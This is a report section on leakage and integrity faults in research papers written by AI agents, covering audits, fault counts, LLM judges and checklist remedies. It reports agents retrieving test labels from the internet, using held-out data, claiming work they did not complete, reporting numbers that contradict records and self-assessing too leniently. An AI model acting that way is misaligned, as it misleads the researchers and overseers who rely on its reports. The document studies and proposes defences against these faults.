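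The audit agent also identified the round in which the download happened, so the researchers could undo the leak without discarding the earlier rounds. They restored the project to the end of round 5, blocked specific web addresses, isolated the system's files and restarted at round 6. Later audits found no further access to the test data, though they could have missed some. Kosmos had also retrieved ProteinGym's labels and scores from the internet, so the researchers excluded it from the comparison.

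The download was relatively easy to establish because it left a file and a log entry. A chest drain in an X-ray leaves neither, so even a complete record of the project would not show that anything was wrong.

### Leaks among the faults in agents' papers

*Into the Unknown* looked for faults that agents had produced on their own. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed its integrity check. A paper could have several faults, and most of those recorded weren't leaks.

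| Fault | Papers |
|---|---|
| Paper doesn't match its code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| Paper claims work that the agent didn't complete | 68 |
| Agent used held-out data during development | 23 |

Only the last row clearly concerns leakage. The problem it describes appeared in 17% of the papers and affected all nine agents, ranging from one paper of 15 for GPT-6 Astra to four each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The 17% isn't a general rate of leakage, since many of the tasks weren't prediction studies. It could also leave out other kinds of leak, such as illegitimate features.

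When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it and asked it to assess its own work, up to five times, so it had several chances to find these faults. They then read the logs of 64 projects. In 58, the agent had been too lenient, for example by treating a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement. In 34, it had recognized a shortfall but described it or worked around it instead of fixing it.

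The count of 114 relies on GPT-6 Astra as judge. *Beyond fabrication* reports that the judge gave a written justification and pointers to the evidence for each criterion, so people can check its findings. It graded 52 papers four times each and reached the same integrity verdict every time for 86.5% of them, compared with 69.2% when Claude Opus 5.5 was the judge. Scientists also reviewed some of the papers, but they answered questions about the research goal, major weaknesses and scientific quality, so their reviews don't provide a false-alarm rate for the integrity findings.

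### Checklists filled in by an agent

Checklists are a common remedy for such faults. AI Snake Oil introduced REFORMS, a 32-item checklist for studies that use machine learning. Nineteen researchers from several fields agreed on the items, which are meant to prevent exaggerated interpretations and errors such as leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier proposed model info sheets, in which researchers explain why their study is free of each type of leakage. Both were designed for human authors, who have to consider each question and give readers a written answer to challenge.

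None of the experiments in this section had an agent fill in either form, but some tested similar instructions. The agents in *Into the Unknown* had all the integrity rules from the start, yet most of their papers broke at least one. But in LeakBench, newer models consistently followed one specific rule about when the prediction takes place. A checklist may therefore help more with precise questions about the study than with a general question about whether the agent avoided leakage.

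Prompts can also raise the number of false alarms. Dong added one sentence to an auditor's instructions, telling it to look for behaviour that the visible tests didn't cover. The auditor then flagged 25 of 56 faulty programs instead of 10. The share of correct programs it flagged also rose, by 12.5 percentage points, but with so few programs this could be chance. The programs didn't clearly improve after revision.

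Research on human reviewers suggests using scenarios to ask about leaks. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model* cites a 1995 experiment in which people who used scenarios to inspect software requirements found more faults than those who used a checklist. In the hospital's study, one could describe a patient who has just arrived with chest pain and ask the reviewer which of the model's inputs would exist at that moment. This is harder to answer with a routine "yes" than "Are all features legitimate?"

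An agent's answer about leakage in its own study is just another claim by the study's author. If the agent wrongly assumes that every X-ray shows a different patient, it will report that the training and test data share no patients. The answer is more useful if it names evidence that a program can check. The system Dong tested can require a source file and a quoted passage for every reported number, and a program compares them. A leakage checklist could similarly require the patient IDs in each part of the split, a log of every time the agent opened the test data, and the source column and recording time of each feature.

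A person will still need to judge some answers. A radiologist who never reads the agent's code could immediately object to a form stating that all the X-rays date from before treatment.
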